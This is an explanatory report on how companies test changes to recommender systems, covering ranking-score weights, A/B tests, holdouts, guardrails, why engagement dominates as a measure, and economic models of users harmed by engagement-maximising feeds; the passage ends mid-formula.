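# Measuring more than engagement when testing changes to recommender systems

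## How companies test a change to a recommender system

A recommender system is software that selects and orders what each user sees in a social media feed, on a video service's home page or in an online shop's product list. Engineers change these systems often. Before they release a change to everyone, they usually test it on a randomly chosen group of users and compare what those users do with what the rest do. They mostly compare engagement, meaning the actions users take on an item: clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent watching.

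A trial of this kind can only show effects on outcomes the company records. A company that records only clicks and watch time may release a change without finding out whether users saw more abuse, thought less of what they saw, or felt worse after some months.

### How a feed gets its order

Most large recommender systems follow five steps, described in *Evaluating recommender systems* (Howard, Neudert and colleagues, 2023), a study for the British communications regulator Ofcom. The system takes the available items, removes those that break the platform's rules, picks candidates that might interest the user, ranks them by predicted interest, and slightly adjusts the order, for example to separate near-identical items. On X (formerly Twitter), the pool of candidates for one visit to the "For You" feed holds about 1,700 posts, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026).

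The ranking step matters most here. For every candidate, a machine-learning model estimates the probability that this particular user will take each of several actions. X (2026) lists fifteen of them in the documentation of its published code. They include liking, replying, reposting and lingering on the post, and also blocking the author or reporting the post. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

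ranking score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

Actions such as blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights, so a post that the user would probably report sinks.

Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, give some of the weights that X published in 2023: 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like. In August 2026 X published new weights, which lowered the reply weight to 5.0. A change like this can reverse the order of two posts. In an invented example, the model gives post A a 20% chance of a like, 2% of a retweet and 0.5% of a reply, and gives post B chances of 4%, 0.5% and 1.5%. Each post's score is the sum of these chances multiplied by their weights. Under the 2023 weights, A scores 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.0675 = 0.1875 and B scores 0.02 + 0.005 + 0.2025 = 0.2275, so B ranks first. If only the reply weight changes, to 5.0, A scores 0.145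 and B scores 0.10, so A ranks first even though the model's predictions are the same.

Li and Gao distinguish the predictions, which are forecasts that can be right or wrong, from the weights, which reflect the platform's judgment of what each reaction is worth. Real systems are more complicated than the formula. Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, describes a weighted average of predicted engagement with hundreds of adjustments for things like the type of media, the tie between user and author, or signs of spam. Platforms also revise the weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* pointed out after the 2023 release. Outsiders see little of this. Bekavac and Mayer found that X's 2025 code release left out weights, thresholds and the configurations of its experiments.

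### From random assignment to a launch decision

A team at such a company that wants to try the lower reply weight will often test it offline first, on stored data. *AutoLR* (2026), which describes software that automates parts of this work, gives the procedure for one industrial recommender system. Engineers combine several click and watch-time measures into one number. A change moves forward only if it raises that number and worsens no protected measure by more than a fixed allowance. A change that passes this screening is then tested on live users before the team decides whether to release it.

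In an A/B test, software randomly assigns live users to the changed system or the existing one. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average in age, taste, free time and everything else that might affect the results. If the groups then behave differently by more than chance would explain, the change is the cause. Howard and colleagues name this as the main advantage of experiments over observing what users see or asking them about it, since a rise in views of harmful content after a redesign could otherwise come from an election or a new group of users.

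The test then typically runs for between 3 days and 3 months, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which brought together 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. An earlier survey of 13 organisations, cited in the paper, found that most tests lasted two weeks or less. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 tests a year. Nobody can study each of that many tests closely, so decisions depend heavily on which metrics the results page shows by default.

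When the test ends, analysts subtract the comparison group's average from the treated group's average on each measure and calculate how large a difference chance alone could have produced. Some companies then look mainly at a single number, called an overall evaluation criterion. Others use one or two core measures and a list of guardrails, which are measures that the change must not make worse. *AgentX* (2026) describes a formal version of this approach, in a recommender system that AI agents help to improve. An agent reads the results and issues a verdict of keep, extend or discard. A change that severely worsens a guardrail is blocked, and one that moderately worsens a guardrail goes to a human reviewer. Some other measures are only monitored. Each business area sets its own core measures and thresholds to suit its goals, so a guardrail protects users from a given harm only if that area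 has put the harm on its list.

People usually make the final decision about whether to launch a change. Sigerson and colleagues' participants agreed that this decision depends not only on estimated effects but also on costs and benefits that the aggregate numbers miss. A test that randomises viewers also provides little information about the people who make the posts, who may adapt to the new ranking. It can also miss users who did not open the app during the two-week test.

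After a launch, a company can keep measuring effects with a holdout, a random group of users who don't receive one or more changes for months or years and are compared with users who do. Holdouts can detect slow effects and the combined effect of a whole season's launches. They also take engineering effort and keep some users from what the company believes is a better product. Sigerson and colleagues found that companies therefore tend to reserve them for their most important changes.

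*Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes a team that used both designs to test one change, a pair of filters against out-of-date items, and judged it by staleness rather than engagement. User complaints were too rare to give a clear answer in any single test, so each week for four weeks the team sampled items that the filters had moved up or down in the feed and had them rated for staleness. The launch measure was the difference between the share of stale items in the promoted set and the share in the demoted set. Afterwards the team switched both filters off for a holdout group for two months. Users who kept the filters dismissed fewer items and engaged more than the holdout group.

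### Four levels of goal, six kinds of measure

The common complaint that platforms "maximise engagement" can mean several things. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) sorted them out in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, which grew out of a workshop with people from seven large platforms. They distinguish four levels at which a measure can serve as a goal:

- Company-wide goals, such as the number of daily users, revenue, or the share of views that went to rule-breaking content.
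- Holdout goals, by which a company judges a team over 6 to 12 months. The team has to move daily users, views or content quality relative to a holdout group that did not get its new features.
- Launch measures, which inform the decision on a single change, typically after a test of one to two weeks. Changes in clicks, views and quality are common choices.
- Terms in the ranking score, such as the predicted chance of a click or the predicted quality of a post.

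A company can pursue different goals at different levels. Its management may value engagement as a means of keeping users coming back, while its teams launch whatever raises clicks. Or it may track views of rule-breaking content across the whole company but not in individual tests. A harmful change can then pass its launch review, and the damage appears later in a company-wide figure that thousands of other changes have also affected, making it hard to tell which one was responsible.

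Cunningham and colleagues also sort the measures themselves into six kinds.

| Kind of measure | What it records | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Whether users choose to come back | Daily or monthly active users, number of sessions |
| Engagement | An action by a user on an item | Click, like, comment, share, watch time |
| Quality score | A rating of the item itself, the same for every viewer | Scores for spam, toxicity or informativeness |
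| Item-level survey | A user's answer about one item | "Is this post worth your time?" |
| User-level survey | A user's answer about overall experience, attitudes or wellbeing | Satisfaction with the service, experience of bullying in the past week |
| User control | A setting that affects what the user sees later | Follow, mute, block, "see less like this" |

Cunningham and colleagues count a "like" as engagement rather than a control, even though it tells the system what a user enjoys. Their reasons are that a like is also a social act, since other people can see it, and that controls directly affect what the feed shows. They count reporting a post as a control, although a report does not always change the reporter's own feed.

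Quality scores come from paid raters, fixed rules or software trained on human ratings. Companies can add up these scores over everything users saw to get exposure measures, which give the count or share of views that went to a given kind of content. Howard and colleagues describe one such measure, the violative view rate, which is the estimated percentage of a platform's views that went to content against its rules. Exposure measures fit easily into an A/B test because the company can compute them separately for each group.

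A small minority of users often produces most of the clicks and comments, and even fewer use the controls. Surveys go to a random sample of users or views, so their results are less skewed, but they collect much less data. To compensate, platforms can train a model to predict how a user would answer and include the prediction in the ranking score. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already did this with item-level surveys. One of them reported a correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

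Clicks, shares of views and survey answers are measured on different scales, so researchers compare effects on them by dividing each effect by the outcome's standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much it varies across people. If users rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and the SD of their answers is 2 points, a change that raises the average by 0.1 points has an effect of 0.05 SD. If the answers follow a bell curve, that would move the average user from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking typically move broad outcomes such as wellbeing and polarization by less than 0.05 SD. They cite a larger effect from a 2022 survey of Twitter users, whose wish to see more tweets of the same type was 0.18 SD lower for the political tweets in their engagement-ranked timelines, or about seven percentile points on a bell curve.

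### An invented trial

In this invented example, a platform shows two kinds of post: useful posts, which deliver what their headlines promise, and bait posts, which have tempting headlines but little substance. Users click on 10% of the useful posts they see and 16% of the bait posts. When asked afterwards, they rate a useful post +1 and a bait post −0.5. Out of every 100 posts, the existing ranking shows 60 useful posts and 40 bait posts. A team tests a new version that shows 45 useful posts and 55 bait posts.

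| Per 100 posts shown | Old ranking | New ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Useful posts | 60 | 45 |
| Bait posts | 40 | 55 |
| Clicks | 6.0 + 6.4 = 12.4 | 4.5 + 8.8 = 13.3 |
| Rated value | 60 − 20 = 40 | 45 − 27.5 = 17.5 |

Clicks rise by about 7% and rated value falls by more than half because the new ranking replaces 15 useful posts with 15 bait posts. Each swap adds 0.06 clicks and lowers rated value by 1.5 points. The random assignment and the statistics are sound, and running the same test longer would only confirm both numbers. The team will release the new ranking to everyone if it decides by clicks and drop it if it decides by ratings.

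A team that had recorded both clicks and rated value would have to decide how much a click is worth. The new version brings 0.9 more clicks per hundred posts and loses 22.5 points of rated value, so it is better only if the company values an extra click at more than 25 points, the value users get from 25 useful posts. Few managers would defend valuing a click that highly. If the results page showed only clicks, the team would have no reason to consider this tradeoff.

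## Why engagement is the usual measure of success

Companies have practical reasons for judging tests mainly by clicks and watch time. Some of those reasons would apply even to a company that cared only about its users' welfare.

### Cheap, quick and precise

A recommender system records engagement as it runs. It has to record likes to display them, and it uses the videos a user has watched to choose the next ones. The data for an A/B test therefore already exist for every user in both groups, and nobody has to pay raters or interrupt users with questions. Engagement also responds quickly. If a new ranking makes people click less, the drop usually appears in the logs within days, well before a typical test ends.

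Precision matters too, because most changes to a mature system have tiny effects. A common rule of thumb gives the number of users a test needs:

users per group ≈ 16 / (effect in SD)²

A test with that many users has about an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. The table below applies the rule to three outcomes of one change, using invented numbers. The change raises clicks by 1%, which is 0.005 SD because the SD of clicks across users is twice the average. It raises the share of users who open the app on a given day from 60% to 60.06%. It also raises satisfaction by 0.005 SD, but only one user in a hundred answers the survey.

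| Outcome | Effect | Users needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 0.005 SD | 640,000 |
| Opening the app on a given day | 0.0012 SD | about 10.7 million |
| Satisfaction survey | 0.005 SD | 64 million (for 640,000 answers) |

Analysts can shrink the first two numbers by adjusting for what each user did before the test. This adjustment rarely helps with a survey because few users have answered it before.

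Cunningham and colleagues quote an internal Facebook document from 2020 that described measures of user sentiment as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". Two platforms at their workshop used satisfaction surveys to judge launches, but most ranking changes affected the answers too little to give a reliable result. Managers who have to decide quickly therefore look at clicks, even though an inconclusive survey doesn't show that users were equally satisfied with both versions.

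### Revenue and the wish not to judge content

Most feeds earn money from advertisements placed between posts, so a user who scrolls further sees more advertisements. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has warned investors for years that its revenue may suffer if users leave or "decrease their level of engagement" (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*). In February 2022 the company lost hundreds of billions of dollars in market value after it reported its first fall in active users.

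Over a few months, though, engagement and revenue can move in opposite directions. In January 2018 Facebook told investors that changes to its feed had cut the time people spent there by roughly 5%. According to Fortune (2018), the company also announced quarterly revenue 47% higher than a year earlier, and its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, assured investors that the business was strong.

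Trying to increase time spent can also expose a company to legal liability. In August 2026, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general in a case that accused it of designing addictive products for children (ABC7, *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial*, 2026). The settlement and a separate agreement with Texas could cost Meta about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). Meta also called on YouTube and TikTok to join it in setting time limits for teenagers (Holt, *Meta will pay up to $18 billion to settle states' lawsuit*, 2026). A company that sets such a limit can no longer count every extra minute a teenager spends as a success.

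Engagement became the standard measure of success partly for financial reasons, but Lewis and Christin (2024), in *The Politics of Engagement in Platform Governance*, argue that it was also an ideal. Facebook's early leaders wanted to expand, earn revenue and build a community, and the word "engagement" seemed to cover all three. They drew on a Silicon Valley belief that a bigger network is a stronger one, the advertising industry's view that media should win viewers' emotional investment, and the view of some academics that civic participation is the most important democratic virtue. They could then treat a rise in comments as a sign of both good business and good citizenship.

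Engagement also appeals to managers because they can rank posts by it without taking a position on which posts are good. In 2016 critics attacked Facebook for using human judgment to decide which topics were "trending". Cunningham writes that the company afterwards shut down many projects that relied on such judgment and replaced them with automatic systems. In 2020 managers told the feed's engineers to avoid words such as "trust", "quality" and "authority" and to speak only of user preferences. Engineers had a technical reason to agree, because predicting a click is a well-defined problem and they can check the prediction against what the user does next. Trustworthiness is much less well defined, and a team that tries to score articles on it may end up in a political fight over the scores.

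### A means to retention

Tom Cunningham thinks executives care mainly about long-run retention, and that critics mistake engagement, a means to it, for the goal. His account of engagement ranking comes from the Integrity Institute, an organisation of people who work on platform safety. He thinks executives would give up a substantial amount of engagement for more daily users, and would accept fewer daily users now if somebody could show with confidence that more would come later. As evidence, he points out that most listed platforms report a single non-financial figure to investors each quarter, the number of active users. He knows of none that reports total engagement.

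Teams still often work to short-term engagement targets, which he attributes mainly to ease of measurement. The table above shows that a test needs about seventeen times as many users to detect a change's effect on app openings as to detect its effect on clicks. Using engagement in place of retention often does little harm, because many ranking changes move both in the same direction. This also makes it hard to tell, even from a company's launch decisions, which of the two its managers want.

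A company without advertising revenue may still use engagement to measure success if it believes engagement is linked to retention. In the mid-2010s, for example, Netflix relied on subscriptions and sold no advertisements. Carlos Gomez-Uribe and Neil Hunt wrote in 2015, in a passage Cunningham quotes, that improvements in viewing time were closely associated with improvements in member retention. Netflix therefore judged its A/B tests by both viewing time and cancellations.

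In principle a company could choose the weights in its ranking score to maximise retention directly. Cunningham and colleagues found no consensus on how to do this. Experiments give trustworthy estimates, but each needs many users and a long time, so a company can try only a few of the possible combinations of weights. Past data are plentiful but misleading. People who comment a lot may come back more because they like the service, and raising the weight on comments won't make others like it.

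Companies have instead tried to find kinds of engagement that predict retention better. Workshop participants broadly agreed that a long comment is a better sign than a short one, that time spent on a post is more informative than whether the user saw it, and that bookmarks and follows are valuable signs. YouTube followed the same reasoning when it moved from clicks to watch time in 2012. Facebook did too in 2015, after users said that a post, such as news of a serious event, could matter to them even if they didn't like, comment on or share it. Facebook's *Taking Into Account Time Spent on Stories* (2015) announced that the feed would also consider how long a user looked at a post. A year later the company added the time people spend reading an article after clicking on it. *More Articles You Want to Spend Time Viewing* (2016) explains that the company counted this time only within a threshold,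 so that long articles would not gain an accidental advantage.

Platforms also want engagement from one user because it can bring back others. A comment, for example, gives the friend who receives it a reason to return. An A/B test that compares viewers doesn't measure most of this benefit, because many of the friends are in the other group or outside the test. Cunningham says platforms are therefore generally willing to accept a small measured loss of retention in return for more engagement.

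As of March 2026, Meta says in its public account of how Facebook ranks posts from friends, groups and pages that it wants the app to be valuable to people over time, "not just in the specific moment when they're seeing this content". To rank the posts, it relies mostly on predictions of engagement. The feed uses more than 100 prediction models, and Meta groups the main ones by how well they identify valuable posts. The top group consists almost entirely of predictions of actions such as clicking, sharing, watching a video or reading the comments. Predictions of whether a user will find a post "worth your time", or a news article informative, are in the next group. The account does not cover the measures Meta uses to decide which changes to launch.

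### What happened when companies turned ranking off

The best evidence that engagement-based ranking keeps people using a service comes from trials that compare it with a chronological feed. According to Cunningham, these trials typically find that the ranked feed leads to 1% to 9% more daily users in the long run and 10% to 99% more time spent.

Twitter ran the longest trial with published results. When it introduced machine-learning ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of its users worldwide on the old timeline, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) reports that this holdout group included nearly 2 million daily active accounts, which Twitter compared with a sample of 4% of users who had the ranked timeline. People in the holdout group had never had a ranked timeline, so their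 behavior can't be a reaction to losing one.

In November 2021, more than five years after the holdout began, its users, who had the chronological timeline, viewed about 38% fewer tweets a day than users with ranking. Cunningham and colleagues take this figure from *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter* (Bandy and Lazovich, 2023), which studied insults and other abuse that broke no rule. The share of such tweets was about 8% higher in the chronological timeline, but its users saw so many fewer tweets overall that they saw only about 67% as many abusive ones (0.62 × 1.08 ≈ 0.67). A company that measured only the share would therefore have counted ranking as an improvement, even though it exposed people to about 50% more abusive tweets.

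Huszár and colleagues point out two features of the design that complicate the comparison. People with a chronological timeline saw posts that users with ranked timelines had chosen to share, so the ranking influenced them to some extent too. The measured differences therefore probably understate its full effect. Twitter had also used differences between the two groups to improve the ranking, so the product being tested changed over the years, partly in response to the test.

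Facebook's trial was much shorter. In February 2018 a researcher there almost entirely switched off ranking for 0.05% of users. Kantrowitz (2021), in *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment*, reported the results from documents that former employee Frances Haugen had disclosed. By Cunningham's account, time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling at a roughly steady rate. "Meaningful social interactions", the company's name for a weighted count of comments and similar exchanges, fell by about 20%. Users hid 50% more posts and saw twice as many posts from public pages they didn't follow, often because a friend had commented there.

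Facebook nevertheless earned more from these users, because they scrolled further to find something interesting and passed more advertisements. Time spent may have fallen anyway because people scrolled longer on each visit but visited less often, and the number of sessions did decline. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) took the result as evidence against the belief that Facebook always puts revenue first, but granted that annoyed users might eventually leave, which would reduce revenue. The trial is also a good argument for using engagement to decide whether to launch a change. A team that judged by ten days of revenue would have removed the ranking, but the falls in interactions and time spent gave an early warning. A three-month study in 2020 found larger falls in time spent, of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

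These results matter less to the debate over engagement than their size suggests. Each trial compared a time-ordered feed with the company's complete ranking system, which used quality scores and many other adjustments besides predicted engagement. The trials show that the complete system holds people's attention better than time order does, but not how it would compare with a feed that gave more weight to survey answers or quality, which is the alternative most critics have in mind.

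Cunningham and colleagues note that chronological feeds in such trials typically keep some content filters and rules for variety, so they usually aren't plain lists of the newest posts. Facebook's 2018 version kept the rules that push down harmful posts, and it still moved posts up when they received new comments. Even so, the researcher wrote that measures of bad content "shot through the roof", as quoted by Kantrowitz. The feed would presumably have been worse if the filters had also been removed, but the trial doesn't show by how much.

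Like other tests that randomise viewers, these trials could not show whether ranking changes what people post, because nearly all of any poster's followers had ranked feeds. A Facebook employee raised this possibility in May 2018 in an internal presentation called "Is Ranking Good?", which Cameron and colleagues describe. The employee answered "Probably" and called the evidence that usage drops without ranking "extensive, and nearly universal". But the employee also argued that ranking hides the posts of friends who have little in common with the user, so accepting a friend request has almost no downside. People then collect friends they hardly know, become reluctant to share anything personal, and give bad content a wider network to spread through. Colleagues disagreed in the comments, and a trial on one user in 2,000 could not have settled the disagreement.

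### Do clicks show what people want?

Some engineers defend engagement on principle as well as for convenience. They argue that people's actions reveal what they want, an idea economists call revealed preference. Someone who watches a ten-minute video has given up ten minutes for it, while someone who answers a survey gives up nothing and may shade the answer towards what sounds respectable. On this view, a company that pushes down posts people choose to read, because raters or survey respondents disapprove of them, is being paternalistic. Most Twitter users also kept the ranked timeline when they could switch back to the chronological one. A 2022 study cited by Cunningham and colleagues estimated that between 1% and 10% switched.

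That last point is weaker than it looks, because people rarely change settings. An internal Meta document from 2021, quoted in a court case, compared two ways of offering users the option to hide like counts. When hiding was off by default, 0.72% of users turned it on, and when it was on by default, 35% left it on. Both figures measure what users chose, but they suggest very different preferences.

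Clicks have a similar weakness. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with a post as it comes close to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Twitter users' lower regard for the political tweets in their ranked timelines suggests the same problem. Economists have formally modeled people who act on impulse and regret it, and such people's clicks are poor evidence of what they want on reflection. Facebook conceded part of this in a post quoted in Digiday's *‘Showing people what they want’*, writing that the best feed combines what people say they like with what the data show they do.

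However, user surveys often don't give the results that critics of engagement expect. In Cunningham's experience, answers to most survey questions follow engagement closely and often conflict with objective measures of quality. People rate misinformation as "informative" and "worth my time". Companies have repeatedly been disappointed to find that users feel fairly positive about content the companies consider objectionable, such as abuse or fiercely partisan politics. One exception came when Facebook asked users whether they would like to see more posts like the one on screen. Using the answers apparently raised both retention and many measures of quality.

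But a company still uses its own judgment when it chooses the survey question. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that they had tried different wordings to find one whose answers matched their existing measures of quality. Former Facebook employees have said the company picked "good for the world" because the answers matched its measures of misinformation. A company that chooses questions this way has already decided which posts are bad and is looking for a question that will get users to agree. It may have good reasons to push those posts down, but the survey doesn't provide an independent reason to do so.

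Field experiments also give the defenders of engagement some support. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues, 2022) used a browser extension to hide toxic content from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Those users spent less time on the three sites, saw fewer advertisements and partly moved to other social media. They also wrote less toxic posts, which benefited other people but would have appeared as a loss in the companies' engagement figures. Cunningham found an earlier version of the results odd, because consumption on Facebook fell by 20% when the extension hid only 7% of the content. He suspected that different kinds of people had dropped out of the treatment and control groups.

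In a later experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), with 664 desktop users, hiding toxic posts made symptoms of anxiety and depression worse by 0.15 SD. This conflicts with the assumption that seeing less toxicity must be good for users. But with a sample this small, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty in a simple comparison of two groups.

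Defenders of engagement can point to retention instead of single clicks, arguing that people who disliked what they clicked on would stop coming back. This argument often holds for clickbait and spam. Cunningham reports that pushing such posts down usually raises long-run retention, so a company that cares about the long run has its own reasons to do it. The argument is much weaker for hate speech, abuse and hyper-partisan content, where pushing posts down often loses the company users. A reader's return also doesn't show whether a post harmed somebody else, such as the target of the abuse. Platforms act as if they accept this, since they often spend around 5% of their total costs on moderating content and accept losing some users as a result.

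## What theory says about judging by engagement

A platform that wants only its users' welfare can still make them worse off if it judges their welfare by engagement. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models such a platform, which can observe only its users' behavior and so takes more engagement as a sign of a happier user. Critics often blame bad feeds on greed, arguing that platforms take more attention than users want to give because they sell it to advertisers, but in this model users can be harmed without that motive.

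### A user with two selves

They compare the platform to the host of a party where a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of chips. The host may refill the bowl, thinking the guest loves chips, while the guest hopes somebody will take it away. Refilling a bowl of salad would probably have been right, but the host can't distinguish the two cases by how much the guest ate.

In the model, the user has a reflective self and an impulsive self. The reflective self decides whether to open the app and cares about what the whole session is worth. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen, and it reacts faster. Kleinberg and colleagues count the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants. The user sees one item after another, and three numbers describe the content:

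- Value (v) is what an average item is worth to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- Span (q) is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self wants another. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
- Moreishness (p) is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self. The user then goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave.

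Each item also takes time that the user could have spent on something else, worth W. On average the reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items, and the user then stays for another p/(1 − p) items on impulse. This gives two formulas:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, the reflective self foresees this and doesn't open the app.

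Moreishness makes a session longer but lowers its value. The table uses invented numbers, with W = 1, to show how this affects a test.

| Content | v | q | p | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing feed | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 items | 3.0 |
| Holds interest longer | 1.6 | 0.875 | 0 | 8 items | 4.8 |
| Padded | 1.3 | 0.875 | 0 | 8 items | 2.4 |
| More moreish | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 items | 0 |

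An A/B test that records session length would show the same 60% rise for all three changes, even though one makes the user better off, one makes the user somewhat worse off, and one removes all the benefit the user got from the service. The padded feed does harm even when the impulsive self plays no part. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

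They proved that these two kinds of harm are the only ones possible in the model. If the content that maximises engagement differs from the content that is best for the user, it must be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value. They also proved that maximising engagement is nearly harmless when no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value.

If the team behind the moreish feed went one step further, to p = 0.8, a session would last 9 items and have a net value of −1, so the user would quit. Engagement would have risen with every launch until then. When moreishness is the only thing a platform can change, the setting that maximises engagement always leaves the user with a net value of exactly zero.

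Moreish content is often more enjoyable too, which makes the pattern harder to spot. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 1.6 + p. As p increases from 0, both session length and net value rise until p reaches about 0.55, where a session lasts 6.2 items and has a net value of 4.5. Beyond that point sessions keep getting longer but their net value falls, reaching zero at p = 0.88, where they last 12.4 items. A team that launches whatever raises engagement would help its users at first and later harm them, while its tests showed engagement rising throughout.

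A recommender system can favour moreish content without anyone intending it. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and views mostly record fast, emotional reactions, so a model trained to predict them learns what people react to rather than what they would choose on reflection. A profit motive can make this worse. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski (2024), in *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media*, showed that a platform funded by advertising can gain from content that harms its users if the content also makes them stay longer. Harmful content lowers what people will pay for a subscription, so a subscription service has no such incentive unless people use it partly because others do.

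### How a platform could tell chips from salad

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out when engagement is a good guide. A company can ask people how they felt about a session and compare their answers with the session's length. If satisfaction first rises with length and then falls, the content probably has high value and high moreishness. The company can also ask how long people had meant to stay. In the moreish feed above, the answer would be 5 items instead of 8.

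Ordinary product tests, such as adding suggested breaks, can also be informative. A break gives the reflective self a chance to leave, so it will shorten sessions a lot if people are staying on impulse but hardly at all if they are still interested. A large fall in engagement after a team adds breaks may therefore be good news. The team should also look at how many people open the app, since average session length can rise among those who still come while others are giving up on it.

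The model simplifies by assuming that users don't form habits, that every item comes from the same unchanging mix, and that the reflective self correctly forecasts how long the impulsive self will keep it there. The last assumption matters when using retention as a warning sign. A user who underestimates p would keep returning to sessions with negative value, so the number of active users would not fall.

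A platform can also change W, the value of doing something else. Staying off a service is less attractive when all one's friends are on it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues estimated the value of TikTok and Instagram to college students, using experiments with real incentives, in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. The students were better off with the platforms by the standard measure, which takes other people's use as given, but worse off once the estimate included the harm of being left out. So even a rational decision to come back shows only that the service is better than the alternative, which the service may itself have made worse.

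### Targets and unmeasured work

Measures also affect the people who build recommender systems. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. They began with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill what the tests covered and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the opponents could be right even if the tests were accurate and teachers responded strongly to pay.

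Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the more attention a worker gives to one task, the harder it is to give any to another. A bonus increases the pay for attention to the measured task, while attention to the unmeasured task still earns nothing. If the worker finds both tasks equally tiring, even a small bonus leads them to give all their attention to the measured one. The employer can't reward the unmeasured task directly and can only protect it by cutting the bonus. If that task is essential, the best contract is a fixed wage. They use this to explain why home remodeling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. The homeowner also wants careful work and good advice, but can't measure either.

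Suppose the value of a feed team's work is the effort it puts into raising clicks multiplied by the effort it puts into checking whether the posts it promotes are good. If the team is paid a fixed salary and asked to split 10 units of effort evenly, the value is 5 × 5 = 25. A bonus for clicks might raise its total effort to 12 units, but the team would put all of it into clicks, so the value would be 12 × 0 = 0.

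Real teams won't go to this extreme. The result assumes that people do a certain amount of work without a bonus and don't mind which task they spend it on, but many engineers care about the quality of what they ship. Effort on the measured task may also make the unmeasured one easier, and Holmstrom and Milgrom found that in this case the employer should strengthen the bonus. For instance, a team that learns to predict which videos people abandon after ten seconds also learns something about how to recognize clickbait.

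They offer two remedies besides weaker bonuses. The first is to restrict what workers can do instead of paying them to do something else. A guardrail in a launch review is such a restriction. The second is to put the easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and the rest in another, with a fixed wage. A platform with a separate safety team has divided the work in roughly this way. But the safety team's changes usually have to pass a launch review too, and if the reviewers look mainly at clicks, they will reject many of those changes regardless of the team's own targets.

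### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote about monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The multitask result describes one way this happens. Manheim and Garrabrant identified four mechanisms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. Each has a plausible counterpart in a recommender system:

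- Regressional: posts with very high engagement got there partly through value and partly through other things, such as a tempting headline. They are therefore less valuable than their engagement suggests.
- Extremal: a relationship that holds in the usual range breaks down outside it. Another ten minutes of viewing may be a good sign in someone who watches for half an hour a day and a bad one in someone who watches for six hours.
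- Causal: satisfied users may follow more accounts, but prompting people to follow more accounts won't necessarily satisfy them.
- Adversarial: publishers learn what the ranking rewards and produce it.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyzes how much harm selecting by an imperfect measure can do. It treats the measure as the true goal plus an independent error. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, the measure remains a useful guide, though a weaker one among the top scorers. If extreme errors are common enough, most of the very highest scores come from errors, and among those scores, a higher score goes with a worse result. By the paper's rule of thumb for such cases, a measure with a correlation of 0.9 with the goal is safe only for picking roughly the top half. Safely picking the top 1%, such as the first 15 posts from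 a pool of 1,500 candidates, requires a correlation of 0.99995.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that recommender systems produce such extreme errors because they change their users' tastes. They support this with a simple simulation, not platform data. If they are right, tests on stored data will miss the problem, because last month's clicks don't show how a new ranking would change those tastes.

### Why the correlation matters

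Goodhart's law is about measures that start out good. Engagement might instead be negatively related to value from the start, in which case selecting by it does harm immediately.

Suppose engagement and value each follow a bell curve across all candidate posts, their correlation is −0.2, and the feed shows the top 20%. The average of the top fifth of a bell curve is about 1.4 SD above the overall average. Ranking by engagement alone therefore raises average engagement by about 1.4 SD and lowers average value by about 0.2 × 1.4 = 0.28 SD.

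Now suppose the platform ranks by engagement + w × value. With a correlation of ρ between the two, the averages for the posts shown change by:

engagement: 1.4 × (1 + wρ) / √(1 + w² + 2wρ)

value: 1.4 × (ρ + w) / √(1 + w² + 2wρ)

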